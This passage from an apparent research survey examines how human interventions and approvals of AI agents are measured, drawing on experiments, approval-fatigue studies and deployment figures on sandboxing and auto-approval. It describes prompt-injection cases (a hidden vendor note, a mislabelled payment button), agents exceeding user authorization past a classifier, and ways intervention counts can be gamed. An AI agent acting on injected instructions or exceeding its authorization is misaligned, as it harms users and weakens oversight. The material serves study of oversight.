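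Whether ReHAC's choice is the best one depends on the number of points deducted for each human step. On InterCode, the helper working alone scores 11 points more than ReHAC and takes about 4.7 more steps per task. If the deduction were less than about 2.4 points per step, it would be better to let the helper do everything.

### Deciding when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, took the opposite approach. They let the user choose a success rate and then tried to reach it with as little help as possible. Their system, KnowNo, controls a robot that follows spoken-style instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal, the robot needs to find out which bowl the person means. KnowNo handles this in three steps:

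1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program removes every option below a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them.

The researchers set the cut-off using 400 practice scenarios in which they know the right action. For a success rate of 85%, they choose it so that the right action's probability is above the cut-off in about 85% of the scenarios, plus a safety margin because the sample is limited. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot picks up the plastic bowl at a cut-off of 0.4 but asks for help at 0.2, because both bowls are then above the cut-off. A higher target success rate requires a lower cut-off and therefore more questions, so the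 researchers can vary the target to plot success against help. For tasks with several steps, they set the cut-off using the lowest probability that the model gives to a right action at any step.

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with. Its guarantee assumes that the person always gives the right answer. The theory also minimizes the average number of options that remain, not the number of questions. Three steps that leave one, one and four options have the same average as three steps that leave two each, but the robot asks once in the first case and three times in the second.

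An agent can also wait until it has failed before asking for help. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) tested this in Minecraft with ten experienced players, each of whom helped an agent through 15 tasks. The agent splits a task into smaller ones and records a failure whenever one of these takes too many steps. It requests help once its consecutive failures exceed a threshold, which was three in the main tests. It could make any number of requests. The researchers measured help as the time players spent reading and answering requests.

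One experiment compared two ways of using a player's advice. In the simpler version, the player read a log of the agent's actions and told the agent what to do. In the other, a language model trained to question experts asked the player for details and turned the answers into a plan.

| Version | Medium tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Player's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 10% | 0 s |
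| Player reads the log | 86% | 68% | 310 s |
| Model questions the player | 96% | 82% | 79 s |

The second version completed more hard tasks with about a quarter of the player's time. A count of interventions could miss this saving entirely.

Wang, He and Lu then varied the threshold on two tasks. The agent always crafted a wooden sword at thresholds up to five, so asking earlier took more of the player's time without raising the completion rate. On the harder task, crafting a stone pickaxe, raising the threshold from one to three cut the player's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%, but above three the success rate fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to the agent struggling for so long that it can get into a situation it can't recover from. Someone who tuned the threshold only on the sword might choose five, at which the agent could rarely make a pickaxe.

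On the pickaxe task, the player's time leveled off at around 50 to 60 seconds no matter how long the agent waited. Once the player's time has leveled off, their share of the time can fall only if the agent spends longer on the task, so this measure has the same weakness as HIR.

### What an enforced limit reveals

The pickaxe experiment shows that a TCR@k calculated afterwards, from runs with unlimited approvals, can miss how an agent would perform under a stricter rule. Suppose an agent with a threshold of one makes three requests and finishes, which counts as a failure at a budget of one intervention. If the agent had been slower to ask, it might have solved two of the problems itself and needed only one request, or it might have got stuck and failed despite later help. Finding out which would require a new run under the stricter rule.

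The experiment by Yi and colleagues comes closest to an enforced version of TCR@k, because its agents had to finish with one round of comments or none. If one round of comments counts as an intervention, Claude's TCR@0 is 39.8% and its TCR@1 is at least 51.2%. The second figure is a lower bound because some of Claude's failed jobs never got a second attempt.

Some experiments enforce a limit on something other than human help. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that writes scripts for engineering simulations, such as simulations of how a beam bends under a load. They ran each of 50 simple tasks three times with each of three recovery strategies, for 150 runs per strategy. The program around the model enforced a limit on how many times the agent could run a script. A run counted as complete if it produced at least one image of the results.

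| What happens after an error | Runs of the script allowed | Completed | Zero-intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | 69.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules patch the script | 2 | 77.3% | 0% |
| The model reads the error log and rewrites the script | 4 | 92.7% | 84% |

The third strategy did best. When a script failed, the model learned from the error log what had gone wrong, as it might have from a human helper. But this strategy also allowed the most attempts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better repairs from that of more tries.

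The zero-intervention rates are harder to interpret. With the first strategy, the agent finished 69.3% of its runs in one attempt without repair, yet none were counted as free of intervention. Lin and colleagues explain the 0% for fixed rules by saying that someone has to confirm a patch before the script runs again. That doesn't account for runs that needed no patch, and they don't explain the 0% when the agent just stops. The gap between 0% and 84% may therefore reflect how the program logged the runs more than what anyone did.

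These rates also differ from TCR@0 because they include failed runs. With the third strategy, 139 of the 150 runs were complete and 126 had no interventions. Between 115 and 126 runs must have met both conditions, so TCR@0 was between 76.7% and 84%.

None of these experiments compares several caps on the number of interventions. Ren and colleagues set a target for success; Feng, Chen and colleagues penalized each human step; and Wang, He and Lu changed how long the agent waited. To check a retrospective TCR@k curve directly, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same tasks with enforced caps of zero, one, two and so on.

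### How far a model can stand in for a person

That would take many runs, and human helpers are expensive. To collect training data for ReHAC, Feng, Chen and colleagues paid 14 graduate students about $10 an hour to work through roughly 2,000 attempts at HotpotQA questions over four days. They used GPT-4 as the helper in most of their other experiments.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human helpers. On HotpotQA, the methods ranked in broadly the same order with human helpers as with GPT-4. They then trained one version of ReHAC with people and another with GPT-4, and tested both with people. The version trained with GPT-4 did better at two of the three penalty settings. The researchers suggest that people vary more in how they help, which makes it harder for ReHAC to learn when to call for help.

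This is encouraging, but the students could consult GPT-4's answers while producing the training data, so the two kinds of helper weren't fully independent. The comparison also covers only factual questions, where any competent helper would look for the same answer.

On more open-ended tasks, results can depend heavily on which person is simulated. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play three personas in each field, keeping the tasks, the agent and the user's private information the same. The table compares the gap between the best and worst persona with the gain from having a helper at all.

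| Field | Change in completion from adding a helper | Gap between best and worst persona |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +13.0 points | 21.8 points |
| Research proposals | +53.3 points | 33.4 points |
| Bargaining | +25.9 points | 63.0 points |
| Shops | +8.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Phone companies | +7.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Airline | −6.5 points | 6.5 points |

In programming and bargaining, the helper's manner affected the results more than whether the agent had a helper. Yet HIR varied by at most four percentage points between personas in any field, so two simulated users can take nearly the same share of the steps and still lead an agent to very different results.

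In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 also played the user, judged outcomes and was one of the agents. The agents that gained most from help were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. Wu and colleagues read this as a sign that these two models are better at using help. That may be right, but a model could instead work unusually well with a user that writes as it does. They tried three other models as the user on a subset of the tasks, but the main results all rely on GPT-4.1.

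Simulated helpers may also give more complete advice than people do. In the Minecraft study, real players' advice worked better when a model first asked them for missing details than when the agent used it directly. A simulated expert that always gave complete instructions would have hidden much of that difference. It would also have hidden the extra work that unclear requests make for people, such as five minutes spent reading a log.

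A simulated helper therefore seems good enough for a first comparison of agent designs when the task requires a definite fact, such as a date or a cabin class. Results with a simulated helper are much weaker evidence of how many tasks an agent would finish with a real colleague, especially when the colleague has to judge a draft or negotiate a price.

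## Studies of the people who approve

Unlike simulated approvers, real people get bored or hurried. In several recent experiments, researchers had people supervise an agent that was sometimes wrong and recorded what they approved.

### How often people approve the wrong thing

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each. Six were legitimate, and six would have broken a restriction the user set at the start. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request itself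 looks wrong.

Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
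| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When people saw only a short description, they approved more than half of the harmful requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, which also took more time. After adjustment, the gap between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points in favor of the combined statement. This gap could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in favor of the combined statement to 3.8 points against it.

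The requests also varied in difficulty. With the full log, people approved 10 of 40 harmful requests when the problem was visible in the request itself, such as a prohibited recipient. They approved 29 of 80 when they had to connect the request with earlier steps. The combined statement lowered these numbers to 7 and 22. It didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of those requests with either screen.

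Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, far more than most users would meet. If only one request in a hundred were harmful and people judged as they did in the experiment, they would refuse about 18 legitimate actions for every harmful one they stopped, with either the simplest screen or the best one. But a user who discovered that nearly all her refusals were mistakes would probably start approving more requests, and would then miss more of the harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare.

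People also miss errors in work that an agent has already finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct output, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well they review.

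Better tools for reviewers can have the same problem. According to Hossain and colleagues, an interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors in an agent's trace faster but also raised their false confidence. They report more mixed results from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which 22 participants used manipulative websites themselves and also watched a recording of an agent using them. Overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

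### An experiment with fewer requests

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared approval systems that send people different numbers of requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning the user hadn't asked for them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

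One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a language model had already cleared eight of the necessary actions, so people saw only the remaining ten. People in the last group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action needs approval | A model clears some actions | The user's own rules |
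|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The second group caught slightly less overreach than the first, a difference small enough to be chance, so the result does not suggest that seeing fewer requests made people more careful. People in the second group spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but that may only be because the model had removed the easy requests and left all seven overreach actions among the ten they saw.

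The group that wrote its own rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them for approval, and they approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The design differed from the others in more than the number of requests, so the result doesn't show that fewer requests caused the extra approvals. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

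Some approvals in this experiment may also have been deliberate rather than lapses of attention. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, and they may have read the request and liked the idea. Without that action, people approved 32% of overreach requests in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% in the third, so the order of the groups stays the same.

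Yan's results are evidence against the idea that people automatically judge better when they get fewer requests. But the results can't show how someone behaves after hundreds of requests, because eighteen decisions in under two and a half minutes are too few to tire anyone.

### Confirmation fatigue

Confirmation fatigue, or approval fatigue, means that people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them. The idea comes from research on older kinds of prompts, which Hossain and colleagues summarize. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. In a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if the dialogs resembled familiar ones. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings is more encouraging because it found that a warning's effect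 depended strongly on its design.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Refusing a request doesn't necessarily end the interruptions, because agents look for another route and may then need permission for that. These are self-reports, so they can't show how many harmful requests people approved as a result.

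*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, an option some users choose because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

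Turning prompts off also reduces the intervention count to zero, which makes an agent look completely autonomous even though neither the model nor the safety of its actions has improved.

Very few requests could cause a different problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that overseeing automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. It draws on Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. When a system rarely needs help, its operator loses track of what it is doing. If this is right, an approver's accuracy might be poor at both fifty requests a day and one a month, and best at some rate in between that can't be determined from an intervention count.

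### Planting errors to test the reviewer

An employer could measure how alert its reviewers are by planting errors. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose this method, which they call habituation testing, in the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The program occasionally shows the reviewer a request with a serious error, and blocks the action if she approves it. For the car rental bill, it might display a payment of 987.00 instead of 98.70. Her catch rate is the share of planted errors that she refuses.

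Hsu and colleagues also want companies to record how long each ordinary approval takes, how often reviewers edit the agent's proposals, and how often they reject them. They use this evidence to classify the agent's autonomy. An agent that needs a person's approval for every important action belongs in one tier, but if the records show that people approve by reflex, the agent moves up to the next tier, where it handles the whole task and a person is only a fallback. On this view, an agent that makes fifty requests to someone who always clicks "allow" is more autonomous than its settings suggest, even though it would rank among the least autonomous by HITL load.

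The ordinary records are hard to interpret without planted errors. A long delay may mean that the reviewer was reading carefully or was away from her desk. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the combined statement were faster than people with the full log and approved fewer harmful requests, so slower review isn't always better. A rejection rate of 1% could mean that the reviewer is careless, or that the agent is wrong 1% of the time and she catches every error. Planted errors can distinguish these two cases because the tester knows how many there were.

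Habituation testing gives a misleading catch rate unless the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Planting too many may make reviewers more alert than usual, while planting too few makes it slow to check whether they are reading the requests, especially when the agent makes few of them. Even with ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches 60% in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching nine or more. At one planted error for every 50 real requests, a ten-error test would take 500 real requests, or roughly 3,000 tasks at the rate Prudentia needed help on o3-mini.

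Hsu and colleagues report no trial of the method. They say that the thresholds need field testing, that employees need protection against punitive use of the results, and that nobody yet knows whether a reviewer's response to a planted error predicts their response to an unusual case in real work.

### Confirmation burden

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, measure the number of requests and the success of attacks side by side. Their count is the confirmation burden:

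confirmation burden = confirmations shown during legitimate tasks / number of legitimate tasks.

Unlike HITL load, this measure includes requests from tasks the agent fails. If agent X from the earlier example asked for approval twice before failing to rebook the trip, its burden would be (0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 2)/5 = 1.2, while its load would still be 4. An agent can still lower its burden by failing before it asks for anything.

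The card is a new kind of approval prompt for agents that operate a web browser. An ordinary prompt may take its wording from the web page, which an attacker can control. In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers 5,000 to the attacker, and the ordinary prompt asks the user to approve "Save draft". The card gets the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, and it appears in the browser's own window, where the page can't alter it. It also warns the user if she never mentioned that recipient or amount. If the page changes either of them after she approves, the program cancels the action.

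| Approval step | Confirmation burden | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 78% |
| Ordinary prompt | 1.00 | 77% | 72% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0.94 | 78% | 0% |

The card and the ordinary prompt interrupt the user about equally often, but one almost never stops attacks and the other always does. The burden measure also gives a single tap on a routine payment the same weight as a decision about a card with a warning.

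No people took part, however. A program played the user, and it refused every card that carried a warning. The 0% therefore depends on a user who never overlooks a warning. With the ordinary prompt, the program approved any action with a harmless-looking label. With the card, the agents still reached the harmful step in 76% of the attack trials. If a real user missed 40% of the warnings, up to about 30% of the attacks would succeed. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because attacks that change the payment after approval are stopped without the user's help. Irshad and colleagues say that measuring how much real people catch would take a separate study.

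### Fifty requests or ten

An example with invented catch rates illustrates the argument for fewer requests. Suppose two agents do the same work, which includes one harmful action. One agent makes 50 approval requests, and its tired user catches the harmful one 60% of the time. The other makes 10, and its user catches the harmful one 90% of the time. The harmful action goes ahead 40% of the time with the first agent and 10% of the time with the second.

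This assumes that the harmful action is always among the ten requests. If it skips the approval step in a share s of cases, the chance that it goes ahead is

s + (1 − s) × 10%.

Once s is greater than one-third, the harmful action goes ahead more than 40% of the time, and the user would have been safer with 50 requests. If the developer had removed 40 of the 50 requests at random, s would be 80% and the harmful action would go ahead 82% of the time. Which requests the developer removes therefore matters at least as much as how many remain. Information-flow control should keep s low for prompt injections, but not for the model's own mistakes.

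Suppose instead that each of the ten requests covers five actions, as an endorsement can, so that both users are responsible for the same 50 actions. The user who gets these requests has to spot the one bad item in a whole email and predict what the agent will do with it, so her catch rate might be well below 90%.

| Requests | Invented catch rate | Harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50, each for one action | 60% | 40% |
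| 10, each for one action | 90% | 10% |
| 10, each for five actions | 70% | 30% |
| 10, each for five actions | 50% | 50% |

Broader requests make a user safer only if she judges them better than the tired user judges single actions. The intervention count is 10 in each of the last three rows.

When an email contains several harmful items, a broad request also makes it more likely that either all of them go ahead or none do. Suppose there are three, and the user catches 60% of bad requests, whether broad or separate. If she is asked to approve the email as a whole, there is a 40% chance that all three go ahead and a 60% chance that none do. If she judges each action separately and independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one goes ahead but only a 6% chance that all three do. The average number is 1.2 either way. Separate requests have a further advantage not included in these figures,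 because a user who catches one bad action would probably stop the agent before it tried the next.

A better measure of human help would weight each request by how difficult it is to judge, and the easiest weight to collect is the time the user takes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took about twice as long to judge the combined statement as the short description, so an agent that halved its requests but needed the combined statement for each would save its user almost no time. Time doesn't measure how often the user is wrong, so an evaluator would also need to know what share of bad requests users catch, for each kind of request.

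The evidence that fewer requests lead to better oversight is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. People report becoming careless, and some turn approvals off altogether. But in Yan's experiment, which comes closest to a test, people who saw fewer requests were no better at stopping overreach. None of these experiments varied the number of requests while keeping the requests otherwise similar. The sessions run by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues also lasted only 11 to 20 minutes, and between 39% and 50% of the actions in them were harmful or unwanted.

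An agent that asks for approval less often can still be safer if an automatic check replaces the person. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. With no reviewer involved, it cut the share of attack runs in which one agent carried out a harmful action from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. The safety benefit came from the check, so it doesn't depend on people paying more attention.

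Endorsements have no such safeguard, and none of these experiments measured how well people judge whether to give one. A direct test would ask some people to approve the ten items on a to-do list separately and others to endorse the whole list at once, with the same harmful item included for both groups. It would run long enough for the requests to become routine.

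## Intervention records from deployed agents

Companies that run coding agents can count interventions during people's everyday work, and on a larger scale than any experiment could. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures, and so has Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. All of these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the products and chose what to count and which months to publish. Nobody outside the companies can check the logs.

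### Interventions per session

Anthropic reports that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a drop of 39%. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results.

The success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the intervention figure is an average per session, so together they don't show that the hardest tasks needed less help. Claude judged both how difficult each task was and whether it succeeded.

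The average number of interventions per session can fall even if the agent needs as much help as before. If staff began opening a new session for each small job, the same tasks and interventions would be spread over more sessions. A change in the mix of work could also lower the average. Suppose hard sessions need eight interventions and easy ones need two. If half the sessions are hard, the average is 5. If only a fifth are hard, it is 3.2.

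An earlier Anthropic study makes a drift toward easier work look less likely, at least up to August 2025. From 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, Anthropic estimated that human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August, while average task complexity, which Claude rated on a five-point scale, rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The longest unbroken run of tool calls in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. But the share of transcripts that involved building new features also rose, from 14% to 37%, and that work may need fewer messages than tasks such as debugging.

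The two studies' figures belong to separate series and don't form one line from 6.2 in February to 3.3 in December. For August, one study has 4.1 human turns and the other has 5.4 interventions. A count of human turns would normally include the opening request, which isn't an intervention, so it should be the larger number if both studies counted messages. The interventions may include clicks on approval prompts, or the studies may have sampled different sessions.

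### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic also looked at how the behavior of Claude Code's users changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without any permission prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. (A turn here is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

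These trends are consistent with each other because an approval prompt is also a chance to redirect the agent. In the untidy run of the bill task, the user could have waited for the approval screen and refused the payment from her savings account there. With auto-approval on, she would have had to interrupt the agent to stop the payment.

A single total can hide this change. Suppose a session has ten turns and, unless auto-approval is on, 20 approval prompts. At Anthropic's rates, new users leave auto-approval off in 80% of sessions and interrupt 5% of turns, so they average 16 approvals and 0.5 interruptions per session, or 16.5 interventions. Experienced users leave it off in 60% of sessions and interrupt 9% of turns, so they average 12.9. The total is 22% lower, although experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often. Even if they interrupted more because the agent was making more mistakes,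 the lower total would look like an improvement.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. It also mentions that these users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. Longer turns could also contribute, since they give a user more time to interrupt.

Growing trust may not fully explain the rise in auto-approval, either. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start, so the two ends of the curve partly reflect different people.

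### Why the work stops

Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches. It also stops to gather diagnostic information or test results (21% of stops) and to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%).

Users interrupted Claude mostly to supply missing context or corrections, and in 17% of cases because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. But another 19% of interruptions had little to do with a fault in the agent. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. A better agent might even increase the share of interruptions by users who had enough help to continue alone, because they would get that help sooner.

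On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. A developer could lower the intervention count by training the model to guess instead, and the count wouldn't show how often it guessed wrong. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops.

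Anthropic also draws data from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Claude classified about a million tool calls, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

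These percentages measure involvement, which is much broader than intervention. Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, for instance when an agent was analyzing a message a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats the 87% and 67% as upper bounds. But it also says it can't see human review that happens later in a customer's own system, which would make the true figures higher. The sample consists of single tool calls, so a job with 200 calls has 200 times the weight of a job with one.

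Anthropic lists further limits. The data come from one company's models over a few months, and staff couldn't read the underlying conversations to check Claude's classifications. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Claude Code's users can also check the work by running it, so they may stop approving each step sooner than someone who has an agent draft a contract, which can't be checked that way.

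### Over half of OpenAI's longer tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, grouped by how long a person would take to do them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one intervention. Another AI agent judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks may well include the most open-ended research, where a researcher would have the most reason to step in.

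The post doesn't define an intervention, so the term could cover answering a question, correcting a mistake and approving a command, or only one of these. "Involved" is also weaker than "needed", since a researcher might join in because she has a new idea, even if the agent is doing fine.

Like HITL load, this figure covers only successes, so together with the success rate it gives an upper limit on TCR@0. If the agents complete a share s of the tasks and over half of those successes involve an intervention, they complete less than s/2 without one. For example, if the success rate were 70%, TCR@0 would be below 35%. The figure doesn't determine the rest of the curve, because a task with one intervention counts the same as a task with thirty.

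In the same post, OpenAI announces that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two claims are compatible because OpenAI defines the intern as working "under human direction". An agent can meet that definition even if a researcher steps in several times a day, so the milestone is more about capability than autonomy.

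How often researchers step in may also depend on how busy they are. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and a growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once. A researcher with four agents has less time to watch each one, so the intervention rate could fall only because some mistakes go unnoticed.

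### When the prompts disappear

Several companies report that their agents now stop for permission much less often. Most of these reductions come from a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program, such as which folders it can change and whether it can use the internet. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the sandbox as a replacement for asking permission before each shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The agent works freely inside the limits.

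Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. The sandboxed agents still ask for permission when they need to leave the sandbox, usually to reach the internet.

When OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, requests an action outside its sandbox, a feature called Auto-review can have a separate agent judge the request by the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

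| Product and change | Reported reduction | As a factor | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox | 84% | about 6 | Permission prompts, internal use |
| Cursor, sandbox | 40% | about 1.7 | Stops by the agent |
| Codex, Auto-review | about 99.5% | about 200 | Stops for human approval |

The factors can't be compared because the companies counted different things. A product that asks before every command also has more prompts to remove than one that already lets many through.

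None of them attributes its reduction to a more capable model. The rule about when to ask changed, but the agent's need for information or correction may have stayed the same. Suppose a session used to have 20 permission prompts and three questions about the task. If a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, about three prompts and all three questions remain, so the total drops by 73% even though the agent needs as much information about the task as before.

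A rule change can still be a real improvement. Inside a sandbox, a mistaken command can't delete files elsewhere on the computer, so a person has less to check. Auto-review doesn't reduce the potential harm of an action in the same way. OpenAI's documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that an action that needed approval still needs it, but from another agent. A count of prompts can't distinguish sandboxing from auto-review.

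Fewer permission prompts can also mean more failed commands. Haugland reports that when Cursor's engineers tested the sandbox, agents often kept retrying a blocked command without asking for wider permission. The agents recovered much better after the engineers changed the error message to show which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend asking for wider permission.

A company could measure the effect of each rule separately by counting how many calls in a set of recorded sessions the rule would have held up, as in the comparison of Basic and Basic-IFC. The reduction that Haugland reports is harder to interpret, because people who use the sandbox may do different work from people who don't. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says users can still choose to approve every action, and the most cautious may well do so.

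### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking by reflex, but adds that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99% of requests, and OpenAI presents it as careful enough for its security teams. A high approval rate thus appears as a sign of carelessness in people but as acceptable in a program. As with the 1% rejection rate discussed earlier, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careless or accurate.

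Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It planted one dangerous command in each session, and the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the idea of approval fatigue more directly than the shorter experiments described earlier.

Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was bad, since rejecting a plan may be a convenient way to revise it. Still, the agent learns more from a response to a plan than from a response to a permission prompt. For an evaluator who knew only these rejection rates, the average response would carry about 0.96 bits of information for a plan and about 0.19 bits for a permission prompt.

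### A new default in August 2026

Many Claude Code users were already avoiding permission prompts before Anthropic changed the product. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain shell commands to run without asking. Most of those rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python script allows almost anything, because a script can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

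On August 14, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, replacing the default of asking the user to approve actions. In auto mode, a classifier model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. It doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project. When the classifier blocks something, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed, though it may ask the user. The program returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week.

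These thresholds keep most of the classifier's mistakes away from the user. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls. Three in a row would be extremely rare if the mistakes were independent, but they may not be, because an agent that retries a similar command is likely to be blocked again. The classifier makes the opposite mistake more often, and let through 17% of a small set of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized.

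In some sessions, the agent has nobody to ask. When a developer runs Claude Code without a user interface, the program shuts down when it would otherwise have asked a person. The session then has no interventions, even though the task is unfinished. It adds nothing to a HITL load, and including it in the average number of interventions per session would make the agent look more autonomous.

After the switch, users who used to approve every command will see far fewer prompts, while those who used to bypass all checks may be asked something for the first time. Auto mode also sets aside the latter group's broadest rules, so the classifier now checks commands that previously ran unseen. Their intervention counts might rise from zero to one or two even though the agent has more protection than before. A chart of Claude Code interventions that runs through August 2026 will therefore have a break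 even if the model stays the same.

### Model, user and product change together

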